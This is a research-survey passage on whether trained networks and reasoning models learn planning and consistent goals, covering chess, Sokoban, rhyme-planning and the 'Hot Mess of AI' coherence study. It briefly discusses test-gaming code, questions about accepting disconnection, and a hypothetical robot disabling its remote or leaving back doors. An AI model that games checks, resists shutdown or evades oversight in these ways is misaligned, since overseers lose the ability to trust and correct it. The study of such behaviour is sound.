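Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), argue that learned goals may also become broadly scoped. Developers train one policy on many tasks, which reinforces goals that help with nearly all of them, such as obtaining resources or information, far more than goals that help with only one. Since these broadly useful goals aren't tied to a particular task, the policy may keep pursuing them in new settings, over longer periods and on a larger scale. For instance, a robot that has kept its battery charged through a thousand different jobs might come to value a secure power supply for its own sake.

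The last step is doubtful. Training on many tasks can reward a policy for charging its battery when that helps, but the policy could learn to do this without ever valuing charging for its own sake. People do sometimes come to want money for its own sake, so the step isn't absurd. Whether it holds depends on how training turns rewards into goals, and Alex Turner, who proved the power-seeking theorem with colleagues, has a different account of that.

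### Habits and shallow networks

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained policies don't optimise reward. He describes reward as a signal that the training process uses to strengthen whatever computation came before it. Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, describes a trained policy as a collection of "shards", which are influences on decisions that become active in situations like those in which reward strengthened them. A robot might have one shard that draws it towards offices when it carries a parcel, one that keeps it away from people, and one that sends it to the charger when its battery runs low. Shards can use planning, so the theory doesn't rule out learned search, but it does make a single search that serves one fixed objective less likely.

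A maze-solving policy gives the theory some support. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), by Mini, Turner and colleagues, examined a network that had learned to find cheese, which was always near the top right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found eleven channels, or grids of numbers inside the network, that tracked the cheese's location. They could partly redirect the policy to other places by editing these channels. So the policy contained a goal that people could change, though the result doesn't show that the policy searched for a route.

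In 2022, Millidge had a different reason for doubt, which was that a single pass through a network seemed to leave little room for search. Search often requires examining one possibility before choosing the next, while an ordinary network passes each observation through a fixed number of layers, so a network with 15 layers has only 15 sequential steps. The objection is sound for long searches. But a layer can do many calculations at once, so a network might examine several short sequences of actions in parallel, and a network with memory can continue a calculation from one moment to the next.

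To settle this, researchers have to look at what networks compute. A network might represent its own later moves but no alternatives to them. It might compare several courses of action. Or it might search for whatever scores well on some objective, so that changing the objective would redirect the same search. Only the third kind of network would effectively be a runtime planner.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

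*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela Chess Zero's network with its tree search switched off. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, which makes it easier to tell what the numbers represent.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. Each has a single winning first move, then the opponent's reply, then a second move by the first player. If Leela chose the first move by looking ahead, it would need information about the second, and they guessed that it would store this information in its activations for the square where the second move lands.

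The researchers tested this guess with activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered copy, for example with one extra pawn. They then reran the original puzzle, replacing the numbers for one square at one layer with those from the altered copy. Replacing the numbers for the follow-up move's landing square in the tenth layer had an effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the winning move from 50 to 13 per cent. Excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most influential other square had an average effect equivalent to a cut from 50 to 37 per cent.

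Jenner and colleagues also found a link that carries information from the follow-up's square back to the square of the first move. This link is a single number, one of about 1.5 million like it. When they set it to zero, the effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles was at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent. They also trained a probe, a simple model that reads information out of a network's internal numbers. It predicted the follow-up move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters.

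The experiments are strong evidence that the network predicts its own later moves, because they show that it uses the prediction when it chooses a move. They don't show that it compares alternatives, since Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line in each puzzle. The researchers also chose difficult positions in which look-ahead was likely. The network learned from games that an earlier version of Leela played using tree search, so it was trained to imitate a planner's conclusions and seems to have learned some of the planner's method. The results are therefore weaker evidence about policies that learn only from rewards.

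Later studies looked for evidence that chess networks consider alternative moves. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves, though the extent varies greatly between positions. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke a newer Leela network down into features and traced which ones raised or lowered the probability of each candidate move. Features are patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning, such as "the enemy queen threatens mate here". In one position, White can checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for a pawn capture and 26.1 per cent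 for another queen move. The researchers traced the checkmating move's low probability to features that overrated the need for defence.

Lin and colleagues found that the network evaluates candidate moves along largely separate, parallel pathways. Comparing alternatives in this way could help a network avoid part of Millidge's objection. But Leela's design gives every legal move its own score, computed from the squares where the move starts and ends, so the engineers built in some of this parallel structure. Comparing several moves side by side is also easier than working out the consequences of each.

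Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, report the finding that is hardest to reconcile with the view that the network plans. They worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, it had the right move at some intermediate layer but gave a wrong one as its final answer. When they repeated Jenner's tests on these puzzles, the look-ahead was working much as usual. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of them, and in 68.3 per cent the network played a quiet move instead.

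Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for cautious play was the cause. When they altered the network's activations to reduce the weight it gave to concerns such as king safety, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles whose solutions it had discarded. In 97.0 per cent of these puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher for the position after the right move than for the one after the move it chose. A planner that used these estimates to pick moves by their predicted outcomes would have played the right one. Turner's picture of several influences competing for control fits this behaviour better than a single search with a single objective does.

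### Plans in a box-pushing game

The best evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. The most studied network is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It runs through its three layers three times before each action and carries its memory from one action to the next. It learns only from rewards, without a built-in world model, a search algorithm or a planner's moves to copy, yet DRC networks have done better at Sokoban than MuZero.

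Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count such a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. To look for plans, they trained probes to predict, from the numbers the network stores for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next leave it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board.

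These predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, form routes that grow as the network runs. Some extend forward from a box and others extend backward from a target until they meet. In several examples, a route ran into an obstacle and the network replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps at the start, the predicted routes became more accurate with each pass through the layers, as one would expect of a search given more time.

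They then tested whether the routes control the network's behaviour. They built levels with a short way and a long way to do the same thing, in which the network normally takes the short way. They edited its internal numbers so that it represented the short way as unused and the first step as leading to the long way. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long way, with edits of similar size in random directions as a control.

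| Layer edited | Player takes the long way | Random edits | Box takes the long way | Random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits were small, but the network changed its course over many moves and usually still finished the puzzle. Bush and colleagues also examined the network at 50 points early in training. It began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once it had formed clear representations of its routes.

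Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a DRC's internal plan predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that the player walks in circles at the start of some levels, which gives the network more passes before it has to commit to a plan. They showed that training encourages this behavior, which no engineer specified.

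A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains much of the mechanism. The researchers found that particular channels in the network represent directions. A high value for a square in a "right" channel means that the network plans to push a box right when it reaches that square. They identified 59 channels that hold the plan and 37 that mostly don't. Erasing the memory in the plan channels at each step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other channels. Erasing only 37 randomly chosen plan channels, to match the size of the other group, still reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

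The network's fixed connections extend these plans one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. These connections in effect contain part of a world model, because they encode where a push to the right takes a box. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it so that another can replace it. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes, and when they cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but after the researchers multiplied the strength of the plan-extending connections by 1.4, it solved a level on a 40-by-40 board.

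This clearly goes beyond predicting its next moves, since the network builds alternatives, rejects some and chooses between others. It is less clear whether the network searches under an objective. Taufeeque and colleagues say that it does, and that this settles whether an acting network can be a mesa-optimiser. In their account, the plan channels also work as a learned measure of value, which differs slightly from the reward. In training, each step reduced the reward by 0.1 points, but the channels don't record how long a route is. The network prefers short routes only because they tend to connect box and target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

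So the network's preference for short routes comes from the speed at which plans grow, not from an explicitly represented score. Under the strict definition of Hubinger and colleagues, which requires an explicitly represented objective, the network is a borderline case. The experiments also changed its routes but not its goal, and it still pushed boxes onto targets. The maze study moved a goal inside a network but didn't establish that the network searched. To combine the two results, a study would have to show that people can redirect a learned search to a new goal of their choosing.

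Even so, the Sokoban results weaken the idea that a machine's design reveals whether it plans, since an engineer would call the DRC an amortised policy from its architecture and training. But the goal it learned is as narrow as the game, and nothing in these studies suggests that learning to plan broadened it. Training on Sokoban is also unusually likely to produce a planner, and the network's grid of numbers matches the grid of the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network without a memory and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

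### Choosing the rhyme first

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, presents evidence that a language model can plan a rhyme before writing the line that contains it. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green".

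The model had therefore picked a rhyme word and chosen the earlier words to lead to it. It had alternatives, since two possible rhymes were active at the same time. But the experiment doesn't show that the model worked out a line for each rhyme and kept the better one, and a strong habit of activating a rhyme early would produce the same result. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that such explanations of language models hold only for the prompt studied, whereas the connections they described in the Sokoban network work the same way for every level.

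Experiments that only read a model's internal numbers are harder to interpret. According to *Before the Choice* (2026), researchers have found information in language models about correct continuations that the models never used. The paper gives three possible explanations. The model may have worked out where each option leads, it may have stored facts about how things are related, or the probe may have learned to reconstruct the answer by itself. Only the first would be planning, and more than one could be true. The "rabbit" experiment is more convincing because the researchers changed the supposed plan and the line changed with it.

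Any plans that models form within a single pass appear to be short. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) describes probes on Llama and Qwen, two families of open models, as they produced random sequences. The models' internal numbers contained information about items they had not yet written, but much less about items further ahead. The probes' predictions became much better as the sequence grew, accounting for nearly 80 per cent of the variation in later items for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen. This suggests that the models settled into a plan partly by reading what they had already written. Larger models may plan further ahead within a pass, as the title of *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) implies. But a model that can write its plan down and read it back doesn't have to fit the whole search into a fixed number of layers.

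## Whether language models that reason step by step are planners

A language model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working towards an answer or action. Each pass through the network produces one token, which the next pass reads along with the earlier text. A network with 60 layers therefore has 60 sequential steps to choose one token, but up to 60,000 to write a thousand tokens. The last layer's result returns to the first layer only through the chosen token, which carries little information (less than 16 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens).

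Millidge's doubts about search inside a network concerned a single pass. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), he also suggested that a planner could form across several linked passes, and he described chain-of-thought prompting as eliciting "a very basic direct optimization" ability. He thought such a planner would probably have trouble forming in ordinary text prediction, but he noted that a scratchpad is meant to pass information forward.

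Developers now train models to use the scratchpad well. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a chain of thought before it answers or acts. The training often uses tasks with answers that a program can check. The model receives a question *x* and writes a chain of thought and an answer, together *y*. A checker 𝒱 returns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training adjusts the parameters θ to increase

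$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\mathcal{V}(x,y)\big].$$

The model attempts each question several times, and training makes the tokens in its correct attempts more probable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how reasoning behaviours arise from this process without anyone programming them or using an outside program to prompt the model to reflect.

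### A search in seven lines

Suppose the delivery robot has to visit offices A, B and C in any order and return to its charger, with enough battery for 13 minutes. It takes 2 minutes to travel between the charger and A, and 4 minutes between the charger and either B or C. It takes 5 minutes to travel between A and B, and 3 minutes between C and either A or B. If someone asks a reasoning model for a route, its chain of thought might look like this invented example.

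| Text | Operation |
|---|---|
| Try A, then B, then C. | Proposes a route |
| That takes 2 + 5 + 3, plus 4 to get back, so 14 minutes. | Predicts the outcome |
| The battery only lasts 13. | Checks it against the goal |
| The leg from A to B is slow. Go back to A and visit C next. | Backtracks and proposes another route |
| Now it's 2 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 12, which works. | Predicts and checks again |
| Starting with B and then A takes 9, and C and the way back add 7. | Tries the remaining alternative |
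| So the order is A, C, B. | Chooses |

The other three orders are these routes in reverse, so the search is complete. When the model backtracks, the failed route stays in the text, so later passes can use it to avoid the slow leg.

But text that looks like a search may not be one. The model might settle on A, C, B before writing anything, then write out the reasoning because similar text earned rewards in training. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests for this by cutting chains of thought short at successive points and measuring how the model's answers change. If the model still chose A, C, B after reading only the first line of the table, the other lines would not have affected its answer. The paper concludes that rewarding correct answers is not enough to make the written reasoning matter to the answer.

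The benefit of this training also depends on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models recover two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-following models on two tests that call for extended reasoning. On a third test, which the paper classes as pattern-matching, the ordinary models recover better.

### Comparison with a runtime planner

| | Runtime planner | Reasoning model |
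|---|---|---|
| Objective | A function in the program | Words in the prompt, plus any aims that training has produced |
| World model | A separate component | Part of the network that also proposes and checks |
| Alternatives | One function scores every candidate | The text considers some candidates, usually in turn |
| More computing power | Finds actions that score as well or better | Often helps, up to a point |

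A reasoning model most resembles a planner in how easily people can redirect it. The Sokoban experiments changed a network's routes but not its goal. If someone replaces the 13-minute limit with an instruction to visit B first, a reasoning model will search for a different route. But its rewards in training came from a checker, and it may have learned to aim for whatever the checker accepts. For example, a model asked for a correct program might write one that only passes the tests. Engineers can read a planner's objective directly, but they have to infer what a reasoning model is aiming for from its behaviour.

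Some errors are harder to catch in a reasoning model because it has no separate world model. If the network wrongly estimates that the trip from A to C takes 3 minutes, it will probably use the same estimate when it checks the route. With a planner, engineers could test the map separately. A reasoning model can avoid this problem by running a program or sending the robot to time the corridor, because the estimate then comes from outside the network.

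A reasoning model also has no fixed rule for comparing alternatives. It might stop at the first route that works, or reject one route for a reason it ignores when considering the next. A longer chain of thought doesn't always help, either. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 which found that chains of thought have an optimal length and that too much rumination hinders exploration.

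The invented chain of thought is still consequentialist planning, because the model chooses a route because of the outcome it predicts. But the model is not guaranteed to search before every decision, as a planner is. It may work out one route carefully and give the next from habit, and we can't predict from its design which it will do.

### When the search is in the code

Developers can also use computing power outside the chain of thought. The simplest way is to have the model generate many answers to a question, then select one with a checker or a vote. The model generates each answer independently, so it can't use earlier attempts to avoid repeating their mistakes.

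Engineers can also write a program that stores several unfinished chains of thought, prompts the model to continue each one, scores the continuations and selects which to extend. This program is a runtime planner. Its code contains the search and the objective, and the language model proposes continuations, as AlphaZero's network proposes moves. Engineers can read the search code or switch the search off without retraining the model. If the model instead backtracks within its own chain of thought, they can limit the length of the text but have no search code to inspect.

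*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses code outside the language model to run a search that needs neither a checker nor further training. The search favours answers whose probability as a whole is high under the model. Suppose the model can give three two-token answers, *ab* with a probability of 0.44 and *ba* and *bb* with 0.28 each. If it writes one token at a time, it will start with *b* more often, since the answers starting with *b* have a total probability of 0.56. The search raises each answer's probability to a power before comparing them. With a power of 2, *ab* gets 0.44² = 0.194 and the other two together get 2 × 0.28² = 0.157, so *a* becomes the better first token because of what can follow it.

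Real answers are far too numerous to compare in this way, so the program takes a draft, picks a random point in it and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It then uses the probabilities of the two drafts to decide whether to accept the new one, and repeats. This method looks ahead, but it searches for probable text, so a wrong answer can score well if the model assigns it a high probability.

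### Imitation or reinforcement

Byrnes fears systems selected for success more than systems that imitate people, so he thinks the danger of reasoning models depends on where their abilities come from. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he attributes 99 per cent of a current language model's competent behaviour to imitation, which the model learns in pretraining by predicting human text.

He illustrates this with rough, partly invented figures for a difficult proof. A network with random parameters would have a 10⁻⁵⁰ probability of writing it. Pretraining raises the probability to 0.1 per cent, training on ratings of its answers raises it to 1 per cent, and reinforcement learning with a checker raises it to 30 per cent. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, pretraining supplies about 156 bits and all later training about 8.

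Counting bits can understate how much reinforcement learning improves an agent. Suppose a task takes twenty steps, all of which must succeed, and reinforcement learning raises the chance of success at each step from 50 to 95 per cent. That gain is less than one bit per step, but the chance of finishing the task rises from about one in a million to 36 per cent.

Byrnes cites three papers from 2025 in support of his view. The first is by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They let models attempt each problem *k* times and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of this is

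$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Models trained by reinforcement learning beat the base models, which lacked this training, when each had one attempt at each problem. The base models overtook them when both were allowed enough attempts.

| | Success per attempt, problem 1 | Success per attempt, problem 2 | Average solved in 1 attempt | Average solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
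| After | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

In this example, training makes the model much more reliable at the first problem but stops it from occasionally solving the second. In one of the actual comparisons, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version after 128 attempts. To check whether the base models were just guessing, Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for the hardest problems that a base model had solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and found sound reasoning for 24 of the 25.

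This is good evidence that the base models could already produce the solutions. But someone still has to find the right answer among 256, and an agent can't make 256 attempts at an action that it cannot undo. Reinforcement learning uses the results of repeated sampling and checking to train a policy that often succeeds on the first attempt, much as AlphaZero's training uses the results of search to improve its first guesses.

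Karan and Du showed that a base model can get close to this performance without a checker. On a set of 500 competition problems, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 49.6 per cent by itself, 74.8 per cent with their search and 78.5 per cent after reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement didn't need the search, because making the model favour its more probable tokens raised the score to 69.0 per cent. The search also produced nearly nine times as much text as ordinary use.

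In the third paper, Venhoff and colleagues studied what reinforcement learning changes inside the model. They sorted the sentences in reasoning models' chains of thought into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they found a direction in the base model's internal numbers that produced that kind of reasoning when added. They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model determined which direction to add and when.

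For four models trained only by reinforcement learning, the hybrid closed about 76 per cent of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model on mathematics tests, although the researchers intervened on only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. When they chose the category at random, the hybrid closed only 20 to 28 per cent of the gap in the two models where they tested this. For four models trained to copy a stronger model's reasoning, the hybrid closed only 11 per cent of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while copying a stronger model teaches it new ones.

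These results support Byrnes on where the steps come from, but they are less reassuring about planning. A search consists largely of deciding when to check a result, when to give up and what to try next. If pretraining supplies the operations and reinforcement learning puts them in order, reinforcement learning could turn an imitator into a planner. The hybrid depended on the reasoning model throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that the base model could have managed the search alone.

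The findings may not apply to the largest models of 2026. All three papers tested models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly on short problems. Venhoff and colleagues also tested one model trained first to copy reasoning and then with reinforcement learning, and for that model the hybrid closed only about 20 per cent of the gap. They acknowledge that low figures like this could reflect a weakness in their method.

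Training on easier problems first can also let reinforcement learning reach problems that a base model almost never solves. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts and makes eight attempts per question, all eight fail 99 per cent of the time, and training then has no correct attempt to reinforce. Practice on easier problems can raise the chance of success until the harder ones begin to produce rewards. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) claims that such a curriculum can take models past the limit described by Yue and colleagues, who had left open whether much larger training runs would do so.

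One reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so older papers may soon stop being relevant. Another asked whether Byrnes would change his mind if reinforcement learning came to dominate training and the models still behaved decently. Byrnes replied that reinforcement learning could use more computing power than pretraining without diluting away pretraining's influence. He would definitely be confused by a decent model that had learned everything from rewards, and probably by one that stayed decent after its chain of thought had become unrecognisable as any language. He might also be confused if models began to produce results that had a probability of, say, 10⁻¹⁰⁰ under the base model, however cleverly one sampled from it.

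That last test is hard to apply. Even if the base model gives each token an 80 per cent chance, a text of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁷, so researchers would have to estimate the combined probability of every answer that would have solved the problem.

Byrnes accepts in *Foom & Doom 2* that enough reinforcement learning could end the dominance of imitation, and says people should then worry more about language models deceiving them. He and his critics therefore disagree partly about how far current training has gone in that direction.

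### How far the models get from their data

Millidge predicted that an amortised policy's behaviour would stay close to what it had learned. One measure of what current models can do is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

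A model can complete longer tasks without moving further from its training data. If a task has 100 familiar steps and any mistake ruins it, a model must get each step right 99.3 per cent of the time to finish about half its attempts. At 99.65 per cent, it can finish about half its attempts at a task with 200 such steps. So a model could double its horizon by making fewer mistakes on steps it can already do, or by learning to detect and correct them.

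Open mathematical problems are a more direct test, since the training data should not contain their solutions, unless someone published one that went unnoticed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it solved two within a fixed budget. In October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with computer-checkable proofs, and said that the others could contain errors. Epoch's run is useful despite producing so few solutions because it gives a failure rate, which a collection of successes doesn't.

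These results count against Millidge's prediction if staying close to the data means repeating solutions already in it, but not if it includes combining familiar steps in new ways. A proof of 30 steps, each chosen from 100 standard moves, has 10⁶⁰ possible forms, and mathematicians have written down almost none of them. But staying close in this second sense provides much less safety, because a harmful plan could also be a new combination of steps that are each familiar and harmless.

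Byrnes doubts that such combinations can continue indefinitely. When a reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* suggested that outside programs calling language models might be enough for major inventions, he asked them to imagine a model trained before linear algebra existed. It would have to reason with matrices, spans and eigenvectors that it knew only from the text in front of it. He expects it to fail at difficult questions, because a model handles ideas badly when nothing like them is in its parameters. Solving two Erdős problems doesn't refute this, since a short proof may not need a new field of mathematics.

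The scores also don't show how the model produced its proofs. The same proof could come from one long chain of thought, thousands of separate attempts, a search run by outside code, or recall of a similar problem. The 66 failures could mean that the model lacked the necessary ideas or that it used up its computing budget. Rerunning those problems with ten times the budget would show whether more computing power helps. It should help a planner, but it might also help a model that only draws more samples.

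## How consistently today's agents pursue goals

A runtime planner pursues the same objective until someone changes it, while a reasoning model may pursue a slightly different goal each time it gets the same task. Warnings about machines with far-reaching goals depend on the assumption that the machines pursue those goals quite consistently. Evidence about how consistent today's models are comes from experiments and from several security incidents in the summer of 2026.

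The main experiments come from *The Hot Mess of AI* by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They distinguish two ways a very capable model could fail. The model might steadily pursue a goal its makers never intended, which is the usual worry about misaligned AI. Or it might be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal, in which case its failures would resemble industrial accidents.

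### Two robots with the same error rate

To tell these apart, Hägele and colleagues use a standard split from statistics:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

Statisticians usually apply it by training a model many times and comparing the results. Hägele and colleagues instead take one finished model and give it the same task at least 30 times. Bias measures how far its average behaviour is from the right behaviour, and variance measures how much the attempts differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between attempts and not from a consistent bias. Over a set of tasks *i*, it is

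$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i}.$$

At 0, the model makes the same mistakes every time. At 1, all of its error comes from variation between attempts.

For programming tasks, the team checks which of several automatic tests the model's code passes. If the code passes test *j* in a share *p*ⱼ of attempts, that test adds 1 − *p*ⱼ to the error, of which (1 − *p*ⱼ)² is bias and *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ) is variance. The same calculation works for deliveries. Suppose two robots each serve four offices and miss a quarter of their deliveries. One always reaches offices A, B and C but never D. The other misses each office in a quarter of its runs, at random.

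| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reaches office D | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| Misses any office at random | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 75% |

The robot that fails at random will usually deliver the parcel if it is sent out again, but the other will keep failing at office D until someone finds the cause.

Multiple-choice questions need a different formula, because some models gave a probability for each option. The error is then the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the right answer. Suppose a model choosing between two options gives the right one 80 per cent on one attempt and 20 per cent on the next. Under this formula, its average answer is an even split. The error is 0.916, of which 0.693 is bias (the error of the even split itself) and 0.223 is variance, so error-incoherence is 24 per cent. A model that answered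 fifty-fifty every time would have an error-incoherence of 0, even though its error would come from ignorance and not from aiming at anything wrong. So a high bias doesn't prove that a model has a goal.

### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench). The team also asked the models questions such as whether they would accept being disconnected. On one of these questions, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt.

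On all these tasks, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. This could be partly because models reason for longer about harder questions, so the team also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts were much more incoherent, although about as many of them were correct. The same was true of SWE-bench attempts with more actions.

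Telling a model to think longer doesn't necessarily make it erratic. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, a setting for how much a model may reason, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. It differed much more between long and short attempts at the same question. A model may write at unusual length when an attempt has already gone wrong, but the study doesn't establish the cause. The team also counted how often the Qwen3 models wrote "Wait", a possible sign of backtracking, and found no clear relation to error-incoherence on the science questions.

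Averaging *E* attempts reduces the variance to 1/*E* of its former size and leaves the bias unchanged. If bias and variance each account for half of the error, averaging ten attempts reduces error-incoherence from 50 to 9 per cent. An agent acting in the world usually can't average its attempts, because it can't undo actions such as deliveries.

### Larger models and an imitated optimiser

The team grouped the general knowledge questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their remaining errors were more consistent on the easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on hard questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence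 better than model size did.

In another experiment, the team trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser. The optimiser's task was to reach the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables,

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{\top}A\,(x-b),$$

where *b* is the lowest point and the matrix *A* makes the bowl 50 times as sharply curved in one direction as in another. A hand-written program walked downhill in short steps of equal length, and the team recorded 20,000 of these walks. The transformers, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned to predict the next step from the current position. They then had to make walks of 2,048 steps by themselves, continuing from wherever their own predictions took them.

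Larger transformers finished closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues conclude that these networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to keep to it over many steps. Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformer had a similar weakness when it switched between winning lines instead of finishing one.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The transformers always produced their most probable output, so the variance is between walks from different starting points, not between repeated attempts. They also couldn't check their progress. A runtime planner would calculate the height of the bowl at each predicted position and correct its course. Hägele and colleagues point out that variance tends to build up unless something corrects it, and replanning is one such correction. Their results therefore apply to trained policies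 and provide little evidence about planners with an explicit objective.

They also argue that a language model is a dynamical system, meaning its present state leads to its next, and that almost no such systems optimise a fixed objective. This is true of systems picked at random, but developers train models with reinforcement learning, which pushes them towards completing tasks.

The idea behind the study comes from a 2023 survey by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the team. Volunteers listed 60 AI models, animals and other organisms, famous people and institutions. Five other people ranked them by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single goal explains their behaviour. The entities ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. The opinions of 11 people are weak evidence about future machines, and an institution may look incoherent simply because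 its members want different things.

### Rare failures

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it doesn't measure how much harm the model does. Suppose a model's error has fallen to 2 per cent and variance accounts for nine-tenths of it. The consistent part is then 0.2 per cent. If that part consists of tasks the model always gets wrong in the same way, there will be 2,000 of them in a million. If the wrong answer in each is to leave a back door in a program, the model could do serious harm even though most of its error is random.

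The measure also has trouble with rare failures. When only one outcome matters and the model gets it right in a share *p* of its attempts, the formula becomes

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p,$$

so error-incoherence is simply the success rate. Suppose the delivery robot disables its remote in one run out of a hundred, and does so skilfully every time it tries. Its error-incoherence is 99 per cent. The figure correctly shows that most runs go well, but a supervisor who took it to mean that the bad run was a muddle would be mistaken. Consistency between attempts is a different thing from persistence within one attempt, and a robot that pursued a new goal each morning with great determination would also count as incoherent.

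Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a further limit, which is that they could measure bias only where they knew the right answer. They divide bias into two parts:

$$\text{Bias} = \text{Bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{Bias}_{\text{spec}}.$$

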